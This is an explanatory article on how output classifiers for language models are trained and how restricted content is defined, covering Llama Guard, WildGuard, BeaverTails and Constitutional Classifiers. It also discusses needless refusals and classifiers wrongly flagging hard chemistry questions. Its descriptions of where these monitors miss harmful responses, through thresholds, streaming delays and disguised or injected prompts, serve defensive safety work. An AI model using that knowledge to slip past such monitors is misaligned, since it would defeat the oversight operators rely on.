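# Output classifiers for restricted content: how they are trained and how restricted content is defined

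## What an output classifier scores, and why a response needs its own label

An *output classifier* is a program that reads what a large language model writes and estimates how likely the text is to contain content that a written policy forbids. Companies that run chatbots and other services on language models use these classifiers alongside the model as a check that does not depend on the model's own training to refuse certain requests. Most are themselves language models, usually much smaller than the model they check. Developers train them on large collections of example responses, each labeled as permitted or restricted. The finished classifier's behavior depends largely on how the policy defines forbidden content and on whether the labels describe the response or the request behind it.

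### From prompt to flag

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The user, or software acting for the user, sends a *prompt*. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running the model picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a special token that marks the end. *Legilimens* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the distribution for each new token *r*ᵢ₊₁ as P(*r* | *p*, *r*₁ … *r*ᵢ), where *p* is the prompt and *r*₁ … *r*ᵢ is the *response* so far. No response exists when the prompt arrives, and random draws can produce different responses to the same prompt. A prompt and its response, together with any earlier turns, make up an *exchange*.

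An *input classifier* scores the prompt before the model answers, whereas an output classifier scores the response. An *output-only classifier* receives the response alone, and an *exchange classifier* also receives the prompt. As *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) points out, whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends entirely on what the user asked for. Even with the prompt included, the verdict is about the response. For example, the instructions for the classifier in *SentGuard* (2026) include the user's query and tell the classifier to judge only the reply.

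The classifier outputs a *score*, normally a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the text is restricted. The operator chooses a *threshold*, and a score at or above it raises a *flag*. One classifier can produce many scores at once. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, use OpenAI's moderation service, which returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories; OpenAI does not disclose the thresholds. They take the highest of the 13 scores as the verdict on the whole response, so a response passes only if it scores low in every category. The classifiers in *PGuard* (2026) have a threshold for each category, with separate settings for prompts and responses. When a response is flagged, the surrounding application decides whether to cut it off, replace the rest of it, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer.

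### Restricted content

*Restricted content* is text that a given written policy prohibits a model from outputting. Wu and colleagues note that service providers use different definitions and category lists. The same paragraph can therefore be restricted on one service and permitted on another, and a classifier has no correct label to learn until someone has written the policy down.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how the company's models should behave, gives a sense of where such lines run. It bars detailed, actionable steps for illicit or dangerous activities. It also permits a general overview of methamphetamine, its chemical components and its dangers, as long as the overview leaves out quantities and procedure. The topic is the same in both cases and the level of detail decides. (The document itself uses "restricted" more narrowly, for a tier between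 "prohibited" content, which the model must never produce, and "sensitive" content, which it may produce in a suitable context.)

Restricted content differs from illegal content. The *Model Spec* has a separate rule on complying with applicable law, which can vary with where the user lives, and it forbids some things that are lawful in many countries, such as political messages tailored to one demographic group. Restricted content also differs from offensive content. When a short, balding professor asks the model to "roast" him, the *Model Spec* treats the rude joke as correct behaviour and the refusal as a violation. Conversely, a polite response can give detailed instructions for a crime. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, includes a sentence that calls for keeping disabled children out of public schools without using a slur, and one of the three models shown did not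 flag it.

Text on a sensitive subject can be permitted. The *Model Spec* allows gore and sexual material in medical, historical or artistic contexts, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions. This is the hard part for a classifier, because a nurse asking about overdose thresholds and a person planning harm will get responses with much the same vocabulary. Lenin and colleagues distinguish such responses by how specific and usable the text is and by the direction of intent.

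### Four combinations of prompt and response

A prompt is harmful if it asks for something the policy forbids, and harmless otherwise. Both kinds of prompt sometimes get restricted responses and sometimes permitted ones.

| Prompt | Response | Example | Correct label for the response | Label copied from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Permitted | A user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password; the model declines and offers help with the user's own network | Permitted | Restricted (wrong) |
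| Harmful | Restricted | The same request; the model lists the steps | Restricted | Restricted |
| Harmless | Restricted | A user asks how toxic a pesticide is; several paragraphs in, the answer turns into directions for making it | Restricted | Permitted (wrong) |
| Harmless | Permitted | A user asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a running program; the model gives the command | Permitted | Permitted |

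A label copied from the prompt is wrong when the model declines a harmful request or answers an innocent one with restricted content. Lenin and colleagues therefore assign labels to the response alone, even though they use the same list of categories for prompts and responses. In their example, a request about arson is harmful, but the response is permitted if it refuses or explains how investigators examine a fire. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) adds a less obvious case, in which the response agrees to help but then provides nothing.

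A response can also be permitted without being a refusal. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), who use the Python question in *WILDGUARD*, observe that a correct answer to it and a needless refusal are both harmless. A harm label does not distinguish them, so some datasets, including the one in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), separately record the harm of the request, the model's compliance and the harm of the response.

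The label of a prompt often differs from the label of its response. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts from four public collections to seven openly available models and had another language model label the 41,944 resulting exchanges. Two people labelled a sample of 1,050, and the model's labels matched theirs on 95% and 93% of it. The prompt and response labels agreed in only 50.46% of exchanges. The paper's totals imply roughly 20,700 permitted and 1,500 restricted responses to harmful prompts, and 19,700 permitted and between 35 and 60 restricted responses to harmless ones. Copying each prompt's label to its response would have marked about 22,200 responses as restricted, and about 93% of those labels would have been wrong.

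The choice of collections partly explains the size of that gap. About five in six of the prompts labelled harmful are prompt injections, which try to override the model's instructions, and a model that ignores an injection will often produce an ordinary reply. A corpus of plain harmful requests might show a smaller gap. The count of harmless prompts with restricted responses is tiny partly because the labelling model was asked whether the response complies with a malicious intent. An innocent request has no such intent, so the count is a poor measure of how often models give restricted content in reply to harmless prompts.

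Another result from the same corpus avoids both problems because it compares the models with one another and ignores the prompts' labels. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models. Of those 509, 159 drew a harmful response from exactly one model, and only 18 drew one from all seven. A prompt's label cannot be correct for both the response of a model that answers and the response of a model that declines.

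### Error rates when restricted responses are rare

Once each response has a correct label, an evaluator can count a classifier's mistakes. The *false-positive rate* is the share of permitted responses that the classifier wrongly flags. The *false-negative rate* is the share of restricted responses that it misses. *Recall* is the share of restricted responses that it catches, or one minus the false-negative rate. *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are restricted. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and is high only when both are high. An evaluator cannot calculate any of these from a log of blocked responses alone. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) notes that a production system's block rate is not an error rate, and that estimating errors requires examples with known labels.

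The false-positive rate concerns permitted responses only, and recall concerns restricted responses only, so neither changes with how common restricted responses are. Precision does. If a share π of responses is restricted, recall is *r* and the false-positive rate is *f*, then

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 responses, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are restricted, and its classifier has a recall of 95%.

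| | False-positive rate 0.5% | False-positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted responses caught | 950 | 950 |
| Restricted responses missed | 50 | 50 |
| Permitted responses wrongly flagged | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 16% | about 66% |
| F1 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, five flags in six are mistakes. Plain accuracy hides this, because the classifier still labels about 99.5% of all responses correctly. A program that never flagged anything would score higher, at about 99.9%.

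Test sets also hide low precision in use, because their builders include so much restricted material. In the six English benchmarks that Lenin and colleagues use, between 16.7% and 57.4% of responses are unsafe. A classifier with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5% would have precision above 97% on all six. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial moderation service, warns that precision on a balanced set overstates precision in use, and recalculates it for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of cases are harmful.

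Figures from less artificial text support the warning, though they concern what people write rather than how models respond. *Baszta* (2026) cites precisions of 11.4%, 31.6% and 77.7% for three safety classifiers on real user traffic, where a few percent of inputs are harmful, and cautions that this ranking of the classifiers does not hold on enriched test sets. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random sample of social media posts, while one model flagged 55.1% when its instructions included example posts. Even if that model had caught every harmful post, fewer than one in twenty of its flags would have been correct.

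In the example above, the threshold must keep the false-positive rate below about 0.095%, roughly the share of restricted responses in the traffic, for most flags to be correct. A threshold that gives the best F1 on a half-restricted test set will usually be too low for such a service. Checking the false-positive rate also takes many permitted responses, since at a rate of 0.05% a sample of 10,000 should contain only about five wrong flags.

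Raising the threshold removes wrong flags but also lets more restricted responses through, so moving from the left column of the table to the right one, which means cutting false positives tenfold while holding recall at 95%, generally takes a better classifier. Existing classifiers can already miss many harmful items. In *Safety-Flag*, the dedicated safety classifiers raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose models, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. Some of those items fell outside the categories the two classifiers were built for.

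How much precision a service needs depends on what happens after a flag. If every flag ends the response, a precision of 16% means the service wrongly interrupts about five users for each response it correctly stops. If a flag only sends the response to a slower and more careful classifier, which *PGuard* supports, the second classifier checks 5,945 responses out of a million, and a low threshold may be practical.

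### What the output side gains and what it costs

An output classifier can judge what the model actually wrote, while an input classifier has to predict what the model will do. According to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), the evidence that a response is harmful is usually in the response itself. The latest prompt may show little sign of a restricted response if the conversation escalated over many turns, or if the model followed an instruction from a web page rather than from the user. The response also shows whether the model declined, in which case there is nothing to block. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on complete exchanges and then tested them with and without the response. On the prompt alone, four of the five had precision of 0.46 to 0.49, meaning that more than half of what they would have blocked was safe. Adding the response raised their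 precision to between 0.58 and 0.64. A classifier trained only on prompts might narrow that gap, but they did not train one.

An output classifier can flag text only after the provider has paid to generate it, whereas an input classifier can reject the prompt before generation begins. A prompt needs to be scored only once, but a response that appears on the screen as the model writes it must be scored repeatedly, at each sentence or even each token. If the classifier waits until the response is finished, the user may already have read the restricted part, and if the service withholds the whole response until it is scored, every user has to wait. Scoring the unfinished text eases both problems, but the classifier may then stop a response that would have stayed permitted, or stop one only after restricted text has reached the user. Mishra and colleagues suggest withholding the first few tokens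 until the first check, which adds a short delay, and still rejecting prompts outright in the most severe categories.

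## Labelling answers instead of free-standing text, 2022 to 2024

### OpenAI's moderation classifier

The first classifiers that developers put around language models resembled the tools that websites use to moderate comments. They scored one piece of text at a time, regardless of who had written it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built such a classifier for its own traffic. OpenAI intended it for both the inputs and the outputs of language models, with a single taxonomy.

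The taxonomy's five top-level categories are sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Three of them have numbered subcategories that run from permitted to most severe. Sexual content is divided into S0 (medical and educational material, which is permitted), S1 (erotic text), S2 (sexual acts that could be illegal in real life) and S3 (sexual content involving minors). Hateful content has permitted subcategories for neutral mentions of a group and for quoting hateful speech to comment on it. The classifier outputs eight scores, one for each top-level category and one each for the most severe level of sexual content, hate and violence.

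OpenAI found its annotators through outside vendors and gave them written definitions with many examples. At regular calibration sessions, staff reviewed ambiguous cases and cases where the annotators and OpenAI's own auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions to leave less to personal judgement. The auditors could not learn much from a random sample of the annotators' work, because an annotator who marks everything as permitted is right almost every time. So for each category they drew 10 texts that annotators had marked as undesired and 10 that the classifier scored above 50%, and calculated the annotators' F1 score against the auditors' labels. To find older mistakes, the team split the training set in two, trained a model on each half and had each model score the other half. They then audited some of the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30%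 of the audited labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the texts with such a mismatch.

Restricted text was also hard to find. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so annotators reading random traffic would have spent nearly all their time on permitted text. Markov and colleagues therefore used *active learning*, in which the current version of the classifier helps to choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large random sample of production traffic in which the team had masked personal information. The team picked some texts at random, so that part of the data still resembled real traffic, some with high scores, which were probably restricted, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Annotators labelled these texts, and the team retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

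An experiment compared active selection of texts for labelling with random selection. Starting from 6,000 public examples, the team ran three rounds of active selection, scoring 500,000 production texts and labelling about 2,000 of them in each round, then repeated the process with random selection. About 40% of the actively selected texts had at least one undesired label, against 3.4% of the random ones. The share labelled as self-harm was 1.85% with active selection and 0.09% with random selection, or about 37 and 2 examples per 2,000 texts.

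The team had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, write examples of the rarest categories for annotators to label. They also used synthetic text to correct false associations. An early version of the classifier sometimes flagged the phrase "all immigrants" alone, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. The team added 69,000 curated examples, including sentences from templates that attached the same insults to groups of people and to objects, so that neither the insult nor the group's name was enough to make a text hateful. This raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), a measure of precision across all levels of recall, from 0.417 to 0.551 on hateful content. Adding a large amount of unchecked synthetic text made the classifier worse.

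The labels describe what a text contains, without any surrounding conversation. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that a death threat counts as violence under their taxonomy even where it would be unobjectionable, as in fiction. The problem is more serious with chatbots, because a reply such as "Yes, that would work" falls into none of the five categories, whatever the user has proposed. The taxonomy also mainly covers what a text expresses or depicts, and has no category for instructions that help someone commit a crime.

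OpenAI has since expanded the list. When Inan, Upasani and colleagues compared OpenAI's moderation service with their own classifier in *Llama Guard* (2023), the service returned 11 scores, including one for self-harm instructions. The version Saglam and Kalogerias used in 2026 returns 13.

### Judging the question and the answer together

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) labels question-and-answer pairs instead of scoring each utterance separately. The paper argues that a filter that scores utterances separately will reject many prompts because they sound harmful, even though a good answer could have steered the user somewhere better. Annotators judge each pair as a whole, so an answer that removes the risk in an unsafe question can make the pair safe. They mark a pair as safe only if it is "risk-neutral", neither promoting harm nor leading to it, in all 14 of the dataset's harm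 categories.

Those categories are hate speech and offensive language; discrimination; violence and incitement; financial and property crime; privacy violation; drugs, weapons and banned substances; non-violent unethical behaviour; sexual content; controversial topics and politics; misinformation about ethics, law or safety; terrorism and organized crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse. A pair can belong to several categories. Many of the categories cover harm that a helpful answer could cause, such as by explaining how to commit fraud. OpenAI's five categories left out this kind of harm.

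The annotators' guide gives examples of how the rule changes labels. If a user makes an antisemitic claim and the model replies only that it agrees, the pair is unsafe, although the reply contains no hateful word. The pair is also unsafe if a user asks for sexual talk and the model replies "Sure!", although nothing sexual has appeared yet. Two years later, *HarmMetric Eval* treated such empty agreement as harmless. Factual errors count only when they concern safety, law or morality, so a badly wrong account of a political event is labelled safe, but false reassurance about eating a dangerous amount of salt is labelled unsafe.

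Most of the questions came from conversations, published by Anthropic, in which people tried to provoke a model into giving harmful answers. Ji and colleagues took the opening question of each conversation and had Alpaca-7B, a small openly available model, write several answers to it, averaging 61 words each. Their first release contained 30,207 question-answer pairs, each labelled by one annotator. A later, larger release has 99,734 distinct pairs from 16,851 prompts. The paper's headline figure of 333,963 is the number of annotations, an average of 3.3 per pair. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe".

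More than 70 crowdworkers did the labelling, and they agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.68% of the time. If that is the share of cases in which two annotators gave the same label, chance alone would have produced about 51%, and their agreement was a little over three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect. For the first two weeks, the annotators had judged safety and ranked the answers in a single step, with only simple criteria for harm. They and the researchers disagreed so often about harmless answers to harmful prompts that a large portion of the rankings was unusable. After the team divided the safety judgement into 14 narrower ones and moved the ranking to a separate step, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%.

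Ji and colleagues trained a classifier, BeaverDam-7B, on the BeaverTails dataset. By 2024 two newer classifiers, MD-Judge and one by Rao and colleagues, had higher average scores than BeaverDam-7B across four benchmarks of responses. One of those benchmarks consisted of 3,021 pairs from BeaverTails.

### Judging the user or the assistant

A single label for a prompt and its response does not show whether the prompt was harmful by itself. Inan and colleagues, at Meta, kept each prompt with its response but labelled the two separately. They objected that existing moderation services each enforced a fixed policy and did not distinguish the risk in a user's request from the risk in an assistant's response. They also describe OpenAI's 2022 work as dealing only with user prompts, although Markov and colleagues present it as suitable for both inputs and outputs. Inan and colleagues' classifier,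 Llama Guard, is a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model.

Llama Guard's input consists of an instruction, a numbered list of categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the answer format. The instruction tells the model to check for unsafe content in either the "User" messages or the "Agent" messages, and only this wording distinguishes prompt classification from response classification. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger and the assistant suggests theft. The correct output is "safe" for the user's message and, for the assistant's, "unsafe" followed by the number of the criminal planning category.

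"Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, and Llama Guard's output always begins with one of them. The operator can therefore read a score from the model's probabilities for that first position:

score = P(first output token = "unsafe" | instruction, categories, conversation).

The operator can then set a threshold as usual. If the output is "unsafe", the model lists the violated categories on a second line. To get a score for one category, the operator leaves only that category in the input and reads the first token again. Scoring every category therefore takes one run per category.

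The taxonomy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Several definitions cover statements that could help people carry out a harmful act. The self-harm definition also has a rule specifically for replies. When a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any reply that does not link to health resources is unsafe, even if it is entirely supportive.

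For training data, Inan and colleagues took the opening prompts from Anthropic's collection, discarded the original replies, and had an internal version of Llama write new ones, some cooperative and some not. Meta's in-house red team then labelled each prompt and each response as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category. This produced 13,997 labelled exchanges, three-quarters of them for training and the rest for evaluation. The red team marked 6,769 prompts and 7,447 responses as unsafe, so at least 678 unsafe responses followed prompts it considered safe, or about 9% of the safe prompts. Mishra and colleagues found almost no unsafe responses to safe prompts in their much larger corpus, but their labelling question nearly ruled out such cases.

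Some categories had very few examples. Self-harm accounted for 96 of the unsafe responses, compared with 4,292 for criminal planning, and only about 24 of the 96 would have been in the evaluation set.

The team altered the training examples so that Llama Guard would follow whatever list of categories appeared in its input. In some examples they deleted categories that the text did not violate. In others they deleted every category that the text did violate and changed the correct output to "safe", so the same text could be unsafe under one list and safe under another. They also shuffled the category numbers. Training ran for 500 steps, or about one pass through the data.

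Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.953 on the responses in its own evaluation set, compared with 0.769 for OpenAI's service. The comparison favours Llama Guard because the labels follow Meta's taxonomy and OpenAI's had no category for weapons or drugs. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored 0.856, and Llama Guard scored 0.847 when its input listed OpenAI's categories. Adding descriptions and two to four examples for each category to the input raised Llama Guard's score to 0.872 without further training.

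In 2024, Meta replaced Llama Guard with Llama Guard 2, which uses the newer Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. According to Rao and colleagues, Meta started from the original training set and focused on hard examples, adding versions of existing prompts with the opposite label. *Safety-Flag* tested a later version, Llama Guard 3, in 2026.

### Refusal as a separate label

Harm labels do not distinguish a needless refusal from a correct answer, so a developer who wants to measure how often a model refuses innocent users also needs a refusal label. Rao and colleagues tested whether a harm classifier could supply one by counting every response that Llama Guard 2 labelled safe as a refusal and every response it labelled unsafe as compliance. This method got an F1 score of 64.1%. Searching responses for stock phrases such as "I cannot assist" scored 71.0%, and GPT-4 scored 98.1%.

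The test set for that comparison, XSTest-Response, was new. XSTest is an earlier collection of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution, and many of the prompts look harmful but are not. Rao and colleagues had several models answer the prompts and had people label the answers. The set has refusal labels for 449 responses, of which 178 are refusals, and harm labels for 446, of which 78 are harmful according to the paper's table of benchmarks. The paper's text reverses the harmful and harmless counts.

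Annotators also needed a definition of refusal. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was a flat "no", steered the user to something else, or did some of the requested tasks but declined another. They did not count a reply that declined and then answered anyway, answered with warnings attached, or tried to answer but did so badly. They also did not count a reply that corrected a false assumption, such as one explaining that a fictional character has no social security number.

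WildGuard, the classifier that Rao and colleagues trained, labels three things at once: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. Its training set has 86,759 items, made up of 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 prompts with responses. The synthetic prompts cover 13 kinds of harm under four headings (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses), and some are worded to disguise the request.

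To produce responses, the team sent each synthetic prompt to a group of eight models with an added line asking the model to comply or to refuse. GPT-4 then labelled the candidates for all three tasks, and the team reassigned those that had not turned out as intended. This gave 17,821 prompts, each with one refusal and one compliant response. The team also examined the mistakes of an early classifier, most of which involved answers with caveats or warnings, and had GPT-4 write 2,334 more responses of the kinds the classifier had mislabelled.

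Of the 17,821 prompts, 10,551 are harmful. Each of these appears once with a refusal and once with an answer that is usually harmful, so a classifier cannot get both labels right by looking at the prompt alone. For the 7,270 harmless prompts, both the refusal and the answer are normally permitted, and the team had no step for producing restricted responses to them. A classifier could therefore do well in training on the harmless prompts by copying the prompt's label.

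People checked GPT-4's labels on a sample of 500 items. The majority of annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for prompt harm and 95% for refusal, but only 82% for response harm. For the separate test set, WildGuardTest, three people labelled each exchange and the majority decided the label. WildGuardTest has 5,299 labels across the three tasks, so it contains about 1,750 exchanges. Of its 1,766 labels for response harm, 299 are "harmful".

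WildGuard's input template begins with a statement that the model is a classifier for interactions between people and language models, followed by the three questions. The prompt and the response come next, each with a heading. The model answers on three lines, in order, whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. When an item has no response, that field is empty and the correct answer to the last two questions is "N/A". Because a language model generates its output in order, its verdict on the response can depend on its earlier verdict on the prompt.

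The team started with Mistral-7B-v0.3, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it for two passes through the data, with 128 items per batch, a maximum length of 4,096 tokens and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Training took about five hours on four A100 graphics processors. Five other starting models performed similarly at detecting response harm on WildGuardTest, with F1 between 75.0% and 78.7%, compared with 75.4% for Mistral.

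Rao and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task, to find out whether learning the three together helps. For prompt harm and refusal it made little difference. (The paper's tables disagree about the model trained on prompt harm alone, and in one of them it beats the shared model on public benchmarks.) For response harm the shared model did considerably better on three of the four public benchmarks, as these F1 scores show:

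| Test set for response harm | All three tasks | Response harm only | All three tasks, without annotator-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86.3% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
| SafeRLHF | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| BeaverTails | 84.4% | 78.5% | 79.6% |
| XSTest-Response | 94.7% | 82.6% | 81.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.7% |

The last column comes from a different experiment, which removed the 9,491 annotator-written items from the training set. These items are prompts without responses, so removing them takes away no labels for response harm. Yet the scores fall by almost the same amounts as when the model trains on response harm alone. The benefit of shared training may therefore come mostly from the extra labelled prompts rather than from learning about refusals. If so, part of the model's apparent skill at judging responses is familiarity with the prompts. Many of the extra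 prompts come from Anthropic's collections, which also supplied most of the questions in BeaverTails, and SafeRLHF shares its prompts with BeaverTails.

In a simulated chat service, WildGuard checked the prompts to Tulu 2, an openly available model, and the model's responses. The share of 2,000 disguised harmful prompts that received an answer fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. The service refused one of 250 harmless prompts with similar wording. The experiment does not show how much the response check contributed to the drop.

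Newer classifiers such as PGuard and HaloGuard 2.0 have since appeared, but the three labels have lasted, for example in the dataset of *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*

### Other changes in data and categories

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) covers only four types of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. Its main change was in the data, most of which is synthetic and comes from a pipeline in which a language model helps curate the examples. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images, so it does not replace the original for text.

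Ghosh and Varshney (2025), by contrast, expanded the taxonomy in *Aegis2.0* to 12 top-level categories with 9 finer subcategories. The dataset has 34,248 samples and replaces an earlier Aegis set from 2024, whose annotators could mark ambiguous cases as "Needs Caution". People still did part of the labelling, but a "jury" of several language models helped assess whether responses were safe. Ghosh and Varshney also wanted data that companies could use in products, unlike BeaverTails, which has a non-commercial licence.

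### Prompted filters

A developer in 2023 could also classify text without training a model. With a *prompted filter*, the software asks a general-purpose language model whether a text is harmful, sometimes supplying a policy to apply, and uses the answer as the verdict. Changing the policy only requires editing the instructions, whereas a classifier with fixed categories needs new labels and retraining.

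Whether this worked depended heavily on the model. Inan and colleagues found that the untuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 produced no usable verdicts. GPT-4 did much better. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4, their own trained classifier and human annotators judge four models' answers to 140 harmful prompts, ten for each of their categories. GPT-4 agreed more closely with the annotators than the trained classifier did.

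Rao and colleagues asked GPT-4 three short questions about each exchange: whether an assistant should answer the request, whether the response answers or refuses, and, if it answers, whether it is harmful. They also tried longer prompts with guidelines or step-by-step reasoning, but the short prompt worked best overall. With it, GPT-4 had an F1 on WildGuardTest of 77.3% for response harm and 92.4% for refusal, compared with WildGuard's 75.4% and 88.6%. These results may overstate GPT-4's lead, because the team had used GPT-4 to flag labels in the test set for review.

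Prompted models had practical disadvantages. Every response required an expensive call to a large commercial model, which the provider could change at any time. Inan and colleagues also got only a verdict from GPT-4, not a probability, so they had no threshold to adjust. Developers increasingly used prompted models to label data for smaller classifiers, as Rao and colleagues did. The classifiers in HarmBench, a benchmark of how well models resist harmful requests, were trained to reproduce GPT-4's judgements.

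### Brief definitions and finished responses

The first of the three questions to GPT-4 was whether an assistant should answer "according to reasonable AI assistant policies", but the instructions did not define those policies. Human annotators had somewhat more guidance. WildGuard's instructions describe harmful content in five bullet points, the last of which covers anything else that is harmful by common sense. Llama Guard's definitions are one or two sentences each. Under criminal planning, a statement is unsafe if it could help people carry out a specific crime, but the definition does not specify how much detail that takes, so a general account of how burglars choose houses could be labelled either safe or unsafe.

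In such cases the label depends on the annotator's intuition, and annotators differ. On WildGuardTest, their agreement about response harm had a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For refusal, where the instructions describe nine kinds of reply and how to count each one, kappa was 0.72. Refusals may be easier to recognize, but the improvement in BeaverTails after its annotators received narrower questions also suggests that more specific instructions help. A majority vote gives every item a label without clarifying the policy. Markov and colleagues warn that it can also suppress the views of minorities, including people the text is about.

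BeaverTails, Llama Guard and WildGuard attach their labels to finished responses. A response that is harmless for three paragraphs and restricted in the fourth gets a single "unsafe" label, which doesn't record where the restricted content begins. An operator can run a classifier trained on these labels on half a response, but the training data doesn't show what the right verdict would be at that point. A service that displays text as the model writes it needs that verdict before the user reads the fourth paragraph.

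## Written rules for permitted and restricted content, and training data made from them, 2025

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a method that starts from a written policy instead of a collection of text. They list what is restricted and what is permitted in one narrow field, then have language models write training examples that cover the list. Each example gets its label from the entry it was written for, so nobody has to read the example and decide. The researchers call the list a *constitution*, after Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic technique that trains a chatbot on written principles. Anthropic's blog post announcing the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), illustrates the idea with a recipe for mustard, which is permitted, and a recipe for mustard gas, which is restricted.

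### Uplift as the test

Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop language models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They could not restrict content by topic alone, because textbooks and news reports cover these weapons too, not just production instructions. They used *uplift* as the test, meaning how far a model raises a non-expert towards the abilities of an expert. They name three conditions for significant uplift. The non-expert must get accurate information reliably, because non-experts usually can't check scientific claims. The model must help with the vast majority of the separate questions that the project raises. Its answers must also be highly detailed, correct and specific, which excludes general knowledge.

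An appendix roughly estimates how the model's level of detail affects the chance of completing a process of *N* steps, all of which must succeed. Each step is assumed to succeed 95% of the time if the model gives full detail, 50% of the time if it gives half the detail, and 5% of the time otherwise. With an unguarded model, a 50-step process succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the classifiers let through full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest, the average chance per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 steps falls to about two in a million. The team's own simulation gives a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

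Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and its result depends heavily on treating the steps as independent. They point out that a real person who gets a bad answer can often recover by asking another question. This objection weakens the specific number more than the general argument. If a project needs many correct answers, a classifier can reduce the danger considerably without catching every restricted response.

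A classifier scores one response at a time, but uplift depends on a whole series of answers. An annotator could not tell from a single reply whether it gives someone the last piece of knowledge they need to make a weapon. The constitution replaces the uplift test with a list of subjects that can be applied to one text.

### Two lists side by side

The example constitution that the team published covers chemical weapons. Its entries fall into four groups:

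| Group | Some of the entries | Label for this classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chemistry | Acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals; getting round the controls on buying them | Restricted |
| Harmless chemistry | Uses of common medications; the chemistry of batteries; school laboratory procedures | Permitted |
| Harmful, outside chemistry | Making a fake ID; creating ransomware; planning an assassination | Permitted |
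| Harmless, outside chemistry | Gardening advice; writing a research proposal; making a sandwich | Permitted |

The restricted group is the shortest. It defines the chemicals by reference to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. This gives the rule a fixed scope, which the phrase "dangerous chemicals" would not. The three permitted groups together have more than 100 entries. OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy had a few permitted subcategories, such as medical material under sexual content, but most of it described content to detect.

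The permitted subjects include assassination and ransomware because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content. The model's own training, or another classifier, has to deal with those other subjects. Including examples of them in the training data keeps the classifier from learning to flag all malicious text.

Some of the harmless entries are included because their wording echoes phrases in the restricted group. Examples are "scaling up production of agriculture", "developing release systems for a computer program" and "increasing concentration when working". A classifier that flagged text for containing "scaling up production" or "concentration" would misclassify such entries. Markov and colleagues used the same idea in 2022, when they attached identical insults to people and to objects.

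The published rules only partly match the uplift test. The restricted group covers "any conversation" about the listed activities, with no minimum level of detail. The permitted group sets the limit on detail, with entries for school-level chemistry and for "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons". Neither group covers much advanced chemistry unrelated to weapons. This may partly explain why the finished classifiers wrongly flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a very hard science test, compared with 1.50% of those in the easier MMLU. Sharma and colleagues attribute these errors to the classifiers' limited grasp of technical material, and larger classifiers did make fewer of them.

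Unlike the uplift test, the rules do not require content to be correct, so they restrict a production method that would never work as strictly as one that would. This is probably unavoidable, since checking would take an expert or a laboratory, and it errs on the side of caution.

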